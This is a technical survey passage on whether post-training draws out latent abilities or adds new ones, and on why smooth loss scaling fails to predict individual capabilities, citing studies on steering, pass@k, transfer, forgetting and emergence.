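The models in the bracket and automaton experiments started from random weights, so they had no earlier abilities for training to bring out. Post-training starts from a model that has already processed trillions of tokens. If its mathematics score then rises from 60% to 85%, it may have learned new mathematics, or it may now do reliably what it could already do occasionally. These two kinds of gain should transfer differently, because an ability that training brings out could appear on many tasks, while newly learned material should help mainly on tasks that use it.

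### Latent and absent abilities

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call an ability latent if prompting or steering can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. An ability is present in a model $M$ if its average score $m$, over many questions $q$ and many wordings of the prompt $p$, stays clearly above a baseline $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q,p}\,[\,m(M; q, p)\,] \geq \tau$$

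Averaging over wordings prevents one lucky prompt from determining the result. An ability is called atomic if post-training raises this average by no more than a small threshold, and non-atomic otherwise.

Gemma 2 9B, a base model from Google, has a latent ability to reason step by step. It solved 3.0% of a set of school word problems when asked for the answer alone, and 66.6% when asked to reason first. The 2-billion-parameter version improved only from 5.8% to 13.3%. Someone who tested both models with only the first prompt would have concluded that the smaller one was better at arithmetic.

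The researchers then tried to elicit more ability than a prompt could. Their Master Key Hypothesis is that an ability corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that a linear map can carry this direction from one model to another. They computed the average difference between the activations of a post-trained Qwen3-4B and its base model on the same questions. They then mapped this difference into the activation space of Qwen3-14B-Base and added it at every layer as that model answered. On one mathematics test, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 61.1% with a step-by-step prompt and 71.3% with this steering. The post-trained 14B model scored 67.8%.

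A tester using only prompts would have concluded that the base model lacked whatever post-training added. Steering produced a gain at least as large without changing any weights, so the ability now counts as latent. Balasubramanian and colleagues call their definitions incomplete, partly because non-atomic abilities turned out to be transferable in this way. A thousand attempts per question, or light training on ten examples, might again change which abilities count as latent. It is therefore more precise to call an ability latent relative to a particular method and amount of effort.

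The steering result has weaknesses. The post-trained 4B model scored 75.6% on the same test, so the larger post-trained model's 67.8% is a low standard for comparison. The steering direction also came from a post-trained model, so it may have carried over some of what post-training produced. When the same procedure was used to transfer from the 14B models to the 4B base model, it lowered the score from 52.3% to 49.5%.

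### Small changes to the weights

Post-training often needs to change surprisingly little. A low-rank adapter leaves a pre-trained weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter with one column in $B$ and one row in $A$ has only 8,192. Researchers say a task has low intrinsic dimension if adjusting a small number of values achieves most of the performance of full training.

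Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used reinforcement learning to train an ordinary adapter for Qwen3.5-4B, then trained a much smaller adapter to imitate the result. The smaller adapter had 3,984 adjustable numbers, 16 at each of 249 places in the network. It kept 84% to 97% of the larger adapter's accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. After rounding, each small adapter fitted into less than a kilobyte.

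A kilobyte is too small to store much algebra, so the pre-trained weights must have supplied almost all the knowledge. This suggests that post-training reuses what pre-training built, but it doesn't prove that the base model already had the ability. A few bytes can specify a new combination of existing operations, just as a one-line program can use a large library to compute something new. The small change also wasn't easy to find. On mathematics, training the small adapter to imitate the larger one gave about 10% higher rewards than training it directly with reinforcement learning.

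### Pass@k

The main dispute about reinforcement learning is whether it teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them solve familiar ones more reliably. Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A on 90% of attempts but never solves B. The averages over the two problems are:

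| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. The trained versions did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On one, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach, but had also made them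 lose some others.

More attempts also give a model more chances to guess the right number. To check for this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school problems each model solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On competition problems, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, excluding one ambiguous case for the base model. They reached the same overall conclusion in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

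It is less clear what success at a large $k$ shows about ability. Given enough attempts, even a program that picked tokens at random would write a correct proof, so the number of attempts has to be limited, and any limit is somewhat arbitrary. A user who can't check the answers also gains nothing from a model that is right once in 256 attempts. For that user, the trained model can do something the base model can't. The pattern also has exceptions, such as Gemma on BoxNet, where mathematics training helped only when the model had many attempts.

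### Problems the model never solves

There is a simple mathematical reason why reinforcement learning might stay close to what a model can already do. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain it for GRPO, a widely used algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer $i$ determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less probable:

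$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

The reward $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is about 2.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts will get all eight answers wrong 97% of the time.

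Rare successes may not be enough either. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) treats reasoning as a series of choices, with a reward only for the final answer. It proves that such training can fail even on very simple combinations of steps when the base model is poor. For example, a correct first step might lead to the right answer only 1% of the time because the model usually makes a mistake later. If a faulty shortcut reaches the right answer 5% of the time, training will favour the shortcut.

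One reply is that the runs were too short. If training on easier problems raises the model's success rate on a hard problem from 1 in 256 to 1 in 20, the share of groups containing only wrong answers falls from 97% to 66%, and the problem begins to produce a useful training signal. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

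For their own method, they picked ten training problems that the model rarely solved and ten that it narrowly failed to solve in 256 attempts, in each of three rounds. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to these problems, then applied reinforcement learning to a wider set. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

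A few worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning, can make previously unsolved problems solvable. This is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that learning from a stronger model's solutions can add new ways of reasoning. Two of the three tests were competition exams with only 30 problems each, so solving one more problem raises the score by 3.3 points. The available evidence suggests that short runs of reinforcement learning mostly make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. But this evidence comes from open models of at most 32 billion parameters and may be a poor guide to the much longer runs at leading companies.

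### From mathematics to other abilities

A developer who trains a model on mathematics may get other improvements whether or not the mathematics is new to the model. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* examined more than 20 open-weight reasoning models on three groups of tests: mathematics, other reasoning (such as science, code and planning) and tasks that need little reasoning (such as following instructions). If training moves a benchmark score from $s$ to $s'$, the relative gain is $\rho = (s' - s)/s$. The researchers averaged these gains over each group $g$ and divided the result by the average for mathematics:

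$$\text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\text{average } \rho \text{ in group } g}{\text{average } \rho \text{ in mathematics}}$$

The Transferability Index, $\text{TI}_g$, expresses a model's relative gain on a group of tasks $g$ as a percentage of its relative gain in mathematics. If a model's mathematics scores rise by half and its other reasoning scores by a tenth, its index for other reasoning is 20. Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently had higher indices than fine-tuned models, whose index for non-reasoning tasks was often negative. The training method predicted transfer better than model size or design did.

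Because those models also differed in their data, the researchers ran a controlled comparison on Qwen3-14B-Base. They fine-tuned one copy on a larger model's correct solutions to a set of mathematics problems, including the long reasoning that led to each answer. They trained another copy on the same problems with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

| Test | Base model | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
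| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| HaluEval (spotting invented claims) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

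Fine-tuning almost matched reinforcement learning in mathematics but did much worse in programming and on the last three tests. The copy trained with reinforcement learning beat the base model on all 12 benchmarks and beat the fine-tuned copy on all except planning.

These individual scores are better evidence than the index. The base model did so badly at planning that the rise to 65.4% counts as a gain of 511%, which dominates the average for other reasoning. The published scores give an index for other reasoning of about 84 for reinforcement learning and 86 for fine-tuning, although the paper reports 79.6 and 68.6. Without the planning test, the indices are about 15 and 0. The index also becomes very large when the gain in mathematics is small. Another copy, fine-tuned on solutions without long reasoning, improved only a little at mathematics and had an index of 741.5.

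### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a severe loss of earlier abilities during training. The term can mislead, because a model may still have an ability but fail to show it. HaluEval asks for a yes-or-no judgement, so a model with no relevant knowledge could score about 50% by guessing, yet the fine-tuned model scored 2.3%. Much of the drop must therefore come from answers that the scorer couldn't accept.

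*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse in Qwen3-4B-Base after fine-tuning on 5,000 worked mathematics solutions. The model's score on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, fell from 43.4% to 10.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model is less useful as it stands, but some of these abilities may be latent rather than absent, by the earlier definitions. Restoring them with a better prompt or a little retraining would confirm this.

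Reinforcement learning does less damage, probably because the model learns from its own answers, whose tokens already had fairly high probability. Text from another model includes tokens to which the model being trained assigned very low probability. Fine-tuning on these produces large gradients, which can disturb weights that other tasks rely on. In the controlled comparison, token probabilities changed less under reinforcement learning. The words whose ranking changed most were connectives such as "But" and "So", while fine-tuning also shifted many words irrelevant to the task.

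The researchers also reduced the activations to two dimensions and measured how far their average had moved. The results gave mixed support. On mathematics, the shift was 8.5 for reinforcement learning and 19.2 for fine-tuning with long reasoning. On non-reasoning tasks, the shifts were almost the same, 36.9 and 38.2, so their size does not explain why one model improved on those tasks and the other deteriorated sharply.

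Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting, especially over several stages. In *CARE-RL*, Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026) trained Qwen3-4B first to follow instructions, then to chat and finally to do mathematics. The first stage raised the instruction-following score from 28.7 to 38.6, but the later stages lowered it to 36.7, erasing about a fifth of the gain. The mathematics score fell from 52.7 to 48.1 during the chat stage, then rose to 62.3 during the mathematics stage.

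To reduce these losses, Zhang and colleagues recorded the main directions in which each stage had changed the weights. When a later update pointed against one of those directions, they shrank the opposing part to a fifth of its size, and they slightly enlarged parts that agreed. With this method and a better reward model, the average loss on earlier domains fell from 1.5 points to 0.7. The method follows the same reasoning as the gradient formula for transfer.

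### Which prompts and which reward

Mathematics training usually pairs mathematics problems with a verifier, a program that checks the final answer. Conversation training pairs open-ended requests with a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score whole responses. Comparing the two can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the reward. Yin and colleagues separated these effects by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, using the same optimisation algorithm but different combinations of prompt and reward. One type of prompt, "mixed questions", came from the web and covered many subjects, mostly scientific and technical.

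| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (Base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Mixed questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mixed questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

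The last two columns measure open-ended quality by how often a judge, itself a language model, prefers the response to a reference model's.

Scores in mathematics and code barely depended on the combination. Chat training raised MATH500 scores almost as much as mathematics training did, and mathematics training raised programming scores by 24 points even though it included almost no programming prompts. Larger models have similarly gained hacking ability from general training. Mathematics training did slightly better than chat training on the hardest competition problems, scoring 14.3% against 11.7%.

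If conversations about other subjects improve mathematics this much, newly learned mathematics can't account for most of the gain. Elicitation of existing ability is a better explanation, particularly since 1,000 prompts produced most of the improvement. A reward model may also score correct reasoning higher without access to a reference answer. Better formatting accounted for only a small part of the gain. On MATH500, chat training cut reasoning errors from 26.6% to 20.0% of answers, while correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer fell from 1.8% to 0.8%. The broad improvement would also fit the view that post-training selects one of the personas a base model can imitate.

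Yin and colleagues also found that, on competition problems, the trained models they tested beat the base model for every number of attempts up to 32. This is compatible with the pass@k findings, because base models often need more than 32 attempts to catch up.

Open-ended quality depended much more on the training. With a verifier, it stayed low whatever the prompts, and another model trained with 46 times as many of the mixed questions did no better. With a reward model, it rose as the prompts became more open-ended. These results support a weaker claim than Yin and colleagues' conclusion that gains in open-ended conversation require a reward model. Mathematics training with a verifier produced 71% of the best gain on Arena-Hard and 45% of the best gain on AlpacaEval, so a reward model and suitable prompts seem necessary only for the rest. Length and formatting don't fully explain the rest,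 because chat training still scored higher, 77.0 against 62.8, on a version of Arena-Hard that adjusts for both.

Zhang and colleagues got a less favourable result when they trained Qwen3-4B on one domain at a time. Training on chat alone lowered the mathematics average from 53.5 to 51.6, and training on mathematics alone lowered the chat average from 37.9 to 37.0. Only the drop in chat was smaller than the variation between repeated samples. Zhang and colleagues used different chat prompts and a different reward model from Yin and colleagues, and made one pass through the data instead of 15. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, so it isn't safe to assume that chat training generally helps with mathematics.

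### Transfer between four domains

Zhu and colleagues tested every pairing of their four domains, using the small adapters. Mathematics training helped with programming, general knowledge and text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query. Training on the other domains didn't clearly help with mathematics, and text-to-SQL did worst. The researchers suggest that mathematical reasoning is broadly useful, while the other domains don't teach the symbolic precision that mathematics needs.

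Their figures are guaranteed lower bounds on accuracy, compared with the base model's measured accuracy, so they make transfer look worse than it was. For $m'$ test problems with $n'$ answers each, the bound is below the measured accuracy by

$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n'}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m'}}$$

With 4,096 problems, 64 answers per problem and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), this is about 2.4 percentage points. The reported loss of 4.0 points in mathematics after text-to-SQL training therefore corresponds to a measured loss of about 1.6 points, which is closer to no transfer than to serious harm.

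The largest reported gain, 25.9 points from mathematics to general knowledge, may partly reflect a shared answer format rather than better reasoning. Both domains required the final answer in a marked box, and an answer outside the box counted as wrong. Text-to-SQL used a different marker, which could explain part of the asymmetry. The researchers could test this by rescoring the same answers without the box requirement.

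### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They report rapid progress where success is easy to check, but also that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents.

The post-training experiments suggest how such a gap could grow. Even positive transfer widens it if the target improves less than the source. In the controlled comparison with Qwen3-14B-Base, the index for non-reasoning tasks was 29 after reinforcement learning, so relative gains there were less than a third of those in mathematics. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, adding verifiable data didn't raise open-ended quality to the level achieved with a reward model. If a company put most of its additional training into problems with checkable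 answers, its models' abilities would probably become more uneven.

But these experiments don't suggest that a growing gap is inevitable. When Yin and colleagues replaced half of the mathematics prompts with chat prompts and used one reward model to score all responses, the MATH500 score stayed at 78.6 and the Arena-Hard score rose from 65.8 to 76.6. The same approach may be harder to apply to research, because human preferences between short chat responses are fairly easy to collect, while judging a research paper can take an expert days. Success on Arena-Hard is also weak evidence that a model can do months of independent work.

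The rejected papers are evidence of a gap at one point in time, but not that it is growing. It is hard to measure whether the gap is growing or shrinking, because points on a mathematics test can't be compared with points on a judge's preference scale. Repeating the same open-ended tasks with successive models would provide better evidence, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to do this.

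## Why predictable loss does not give predictable capabilities

Before a large training run, developers can usually forecast the model's final loss, but they know much less about what the model will be able to do. Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) was early to point out that loss fell smoothly as models grew, while nobody could predict which specific abilities would appear.

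Developers can forecast loss well and the average score across many tasks fairly well, but the score on a single task is much harder to predict. An ability that nobody has thought to test is harder still, because there is no score to extrapolate.

### Loss and averages

The usual scaling law for pre-training gives the loss of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens as

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

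As in Barnett's law, $E$ is the loss that no training can remove. Researchers find the constants by fitting the formula to small models, then use it to predict the loss of a large one.

The forecast depends on how well those small models are tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of learning rate and similar settings at each size, they could not see a law. With 64 combinations they could see it, but imprecisely, and it became accurate only with 256. Poor tuning may explain why many researchers had found scaling laws unreliable in small models. Even with good tuning, the forecasts are imperfect because small errors compound over a long extrapolation.

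Even an exact forecast of the loss is little help in predicting any one ability, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose an ability matters for one token in 10,000, and training raises the model's probability for those tokens from 0.01 to 0.99. The loss on those tokens falls by about 4.6, but the average loss falls by only 0.0005. A model could learn a thousand such abilities, each suddenly and at a different time, and its loss curve would still look smooth.

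Averages over many tasks hide changes on individual tasks in the same way. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that average scores follow smooth curves, while scores on individual tasks may improve, level off or get worse. If forecasts for 100 tasks are each wrong by about 10 points and the errors are unrelated, the forecast of the average is wrong by only about 1 point. But errors with a common cause don't cancel, so a new training method that raised scores on most tasks would make the forecast of the average wrong too.

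### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Wei, Tay and colleagues accepted that loss follows smooth curves over more than seven orders of magnitude, but they also collected dozens of tasks on which models scored no better than chance up to some size and far better above it.

On one test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Training models of these sizes took about $2 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations for GPT-3 and $10^{23}$ for LaMDA. The threshold therefore depended on the model family as well as the task, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it.

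Performance on a task can stay flat as models grow and still improve at larger scales, as it did on a test called Word in Context. Models must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. GPT-3's developers suggested that it might have failed because it reads text in only one direction, and they proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without that change.

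Some prompting and training methods also worked only in large models. Asking a model to reason step by step helped only above roughly 100 billion parameters. In one experiment, fine-tuning on instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only much larger ones. Other researchers soon trained smaller models of a different design to follow instructions, so the size threshold in that experiment was partly a result of the method.

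### Scores that require a perfect answer

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored answers. Suppose a task requires a ten-token answer and the answer counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability $p^{10}$.

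| Probability that a token is right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens in ten, on average | Perfect answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the improvement in $p$, but most of the rise in perfect answers comes at the end. Schaeffer and colleagues combined this with a scaling law in which the loss per token is $(N/c)^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ negative. For an answer of $T$ tokens, that gives

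$$\text{accuracy} \approx \left[\exp\!\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)\right]^{T}$$

If every tenfold increase in parameters halves the loss per token, from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and the tokens are independent, the share of perfect ten-token answers rises from 0.03% to 2%, 14%, 37% and 61%. A researcher could predict this whole series from the loss per token, but one who saw only the scores of the two smallest models might conclude that the task was beyond them.

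Small tests and large gaps between model sizes make the jump look sharper. A model that writes a perfect answer once in 1,000 attempts will usually score zero on a test with 100 questions. The four GPT-3 models available to Schaeffer and colleagues had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The last step was a 26-fold increase, and a smooth curve with a gap that large between data points can easily look like a jump.

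To check the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues tested these GPT-3 models on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. For answers with four or five digits, accuracy jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong digits, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance. They also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of the claimed cases used one of two all-or-nothing measures: an exact match with the answer, or a point for ranking the right option highest. That percentage would be weaker evidence if most tasks in the collection used those measures anyway. The GPT-3 experiment is stronger evidence because it compared different ways of scoring the same outputs.

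The argument explains how steady improvement can produce a sudden rise in a score. The rise still matters, because people often need the whole answer to be right. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account. The independence assumption is also false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, because a mistake in carrying a digit can affect several others. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had already found that loss improved on six emergent tasks while the scores stayed near chance, but this did not allow them to predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

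Some jumps also remain when the measure is changed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives modular arithmetic and translation from phonetic spelling as examples. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence across BIG-Bench, which divides the range of scores by the median step between model sizes. For scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the steps are 5, 10 and 70, so the median is 10 and the result is $85/10 = 8.5$. This is too low to count as emergence, even though the last model scored 70 points higher than the one before.

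*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the objection on two exam-style benchmarks, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval. Performance began to improve only once pre-training loss fell below a certain value. The same turning point appeared in accuracy, the probability of the right answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain a turning point in the last two measures.

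### The probability of the wrong options

A group that included Schaeffer and Koyejo later found a separate problem with multiple-choice tests. A language model gives each option a probability as a continuation of the text. Researchers ignore all other continuations, rescale the options' probabilities to add up to 1, and mark the model correct if the right option has the highest probability.

Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and each of three wrong options 0.01. When these are rescaled to sum to 1, the right option has 40%, the largest share, so the model answers correctly. A larger model gives the right option 0.04, but it gives one wrong option 0.05 and the other two still 0.01. The right option's share falls to 36%, and the model gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options as well.

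*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measures how much this matters for five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, it correlates a family's scores with the computation used in training. On ARC Challenge, a school science test, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. Only about 40% did after that score was rescaled, and correlations were lower still when the score was accuracy.

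The Brier score changes smoothly, but it was hardly more predictable than the rescaled probabilities. A sudden jump can be predictable, as in the ten-token example, where it follows from the loss per token. But the Brier score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one, and researchers rarely track those of the wrong options. The 2024 paper suggests that scaling laws for wrong options may be possible, which would make the problem solvable.

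### Forecasting one named task

Downstream scaling laws try to skip these details by relating a task's score directly to pre-training loss. A common form is

$$y = a\,e^{c x} + b$$

where $y$ is the score and $x$ measures how badly the model predicts held-out text. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study whose title had announced that language models "scale reliably". Only 18 of them, or 39%, fitted such a law closely. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, rose abruptly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend at all.

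The choice of held-out text could change the conclusion, even with the same models and task scores. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, models trained on two different collections of text lay on the same curve when $x$ was measured on ordinary web text, but one collection seemed much better when $x$ was measured on computer code. On CoQA, the conversational test, the same switch reversed which collection looked better.

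Results also differed between studies that used the same training text and task. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a smooth curve in another. The studies differed in model design and the number of answer options. BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, showed a trend in one study but not in the other, whose models covered too narrow a range of losses.

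The BoolQ result suggests that some irregular tasks would look regular with a wider range of models. The 39% figure describes one collection of tasks and models, and the share could be quite different in another. But a close fit is easier to achieve than a good forecast, because researchers fit the curve after seeing the scores. Lourie and colleagues recommend that researchers check for a regular trend in their own setting before relying on it.

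Accuracy has been more predictable in tightly controlled experiments. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which it often followed a simple power law in training computation. The paper also notes that post-training can change scores a great deal without changing pre-training computation, so a forecast from computation alone would miss the change. Earlier forecasting methods were also untested on graduate-level science or olympiad programming, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

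### A learned predictor

If no single formula fits all tasks, one option is to learn the curves from examples. Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, on 144 pre-training runs, with scores on 66 tasks recorded throughout each run. Its inputs are the task scores so far and the language model's probabilities for 256,000 tokens of held-out text. Two models with the same average loss can differ in which tokens they predict well, and the averages used in ordinary scaling laws discard that information.

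On new runs, NeuNeu's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped law, even though Hu and colleagues gave the standard law an advantage by supplying the true future loss. NeuNeu also worked on tasks and model families left out of its training, including one family with a different design.

The average hides large differences between tasks.

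| Task | Error when guessing the task's average score | Standard law | NeuNeu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.8 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

These errors are in percentage points. An error of 2 points on MMLU is less impressive given that a method that ignored the model entirely was off by only 3.9 points. On BoolQ, NeuNeu was not much better than that kind of method.

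A more serious limit is that NeuNeu's forecast requires data from the first 20% of the run, including the task scores up to that point. The forecast can help a developer decide whether to continue an expensive run, but it isn't available before the run starts. The largest models in these tests also had only 12 billion parameters.

### Equal loss with the same training data

Another reply is that loss does determine capability, as long as the pre-training data stay the same. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared models' losses on different datasets. Changing the pre-training data substantially shifted the relationship between these losses, while changing the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) or the model's design had only minor effects. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on this result when they state that models of equal perplexity, trained on the same data, have the same capabilities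 "even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance".

The claim helps developers choose between designs. If design X reaches a lower loss than design Y on the same data, a developer can expect X to be at least as good on most tasks without forecasting performance on any of them. But developers can't use the claim to predict what a model with a lower loss than any existing one will be able to do. For example, a developer who knows that two future models will both reach a loss of 1.8 could expect them to have the same abilities without knowing what those abilities are.

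The evidence for it is also incomplete. *LLMs on the Line* relates one loss to another, but the multiple-choice results went wrong in the step from a task's loss to its score. The 2026 paper illustrates the correspondence but mostly assumes it. Developers also change their data from one model to the next, often hoping to improve particular abilities. The constants in Hernandez and colleagues' scaling laws for transfer were similarly limited to one source and one target.

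### Abilities that appear late in training

Researchers can also look for sudden changes within one training run, where the model's size and design stay fixed. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) used Pythia, a family of open models with versions saved throughout pre-training. On a logical deduction task, which requires working out the order of several objects, the 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 0% for the first 10,000 steps, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training, step 143,000.

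An extrapolation from the first 10,000 steps would have missed the ability completely. But the later rise in scores was more gradual than sudden, and this is only one task. The usual version of the test offers between three and seven options, so a score of 0% is worse than guessing, and part of the rise may come from learning to give an answer in the expected form. The model with 410 million parameters reached 28% accuracy at step 100,000 and then fell to 4%, so a model may also lose an ability later in training.

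Billa also trained small models on tasks such as addition and sorting. The log-probability of the right answer reached the midpoint of its rise 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy reached 50%. Probes could often read the right token from the activations while the model still gave wrong answers. In these cases, internal measurements gave some warning of an ability before it appeared in the scores.

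Billa proposes another warning sign, the number of directions the activations effectively use on a task. This number collapsed early in training and then recovered, and on hard tasks the collapse always came before the ability. It is a weak predictor because the collapse occurred on every task within about the first 1,000 steps, so it had to precede anything the model learned later. The collapse also occurred in the 410-million-parameter model on logical deduction, where the ability appeared and then disappeared.

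*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) gives better evidence of a truly abrupt change. The probability of the right next token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so the scoring did not create the jump. Patching attention heads from the later version into the earlier one was enough to recover the difference in performance. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time.

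### Different results from the same setup

Training starts from random weights and uses the data in a random order, and a number called the random seed fixes both. Most scaling studies train one model at each size, so they cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers with hundreds of random seeds at each size. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group, with few in between. As the models grew, accuracy improved smoothly with some seeds and jumped with others.

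Suppose that models of five increasing sizes learn an ability with probability 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A model that learns it scores 80%, and one that fails to scores 5%. The average score over many seeds rises evenly with size, from 12.5% to 27.5%, 42.5%, 57.5% and 72.5%. A laboratory that trains one model at each size might instead see 5%, 5%, 80%, 80% and 80%, and conclude that the ability appears at the third size. Another laboratory doing the same could see 5%, 80%, 5%, 80% and 80%.

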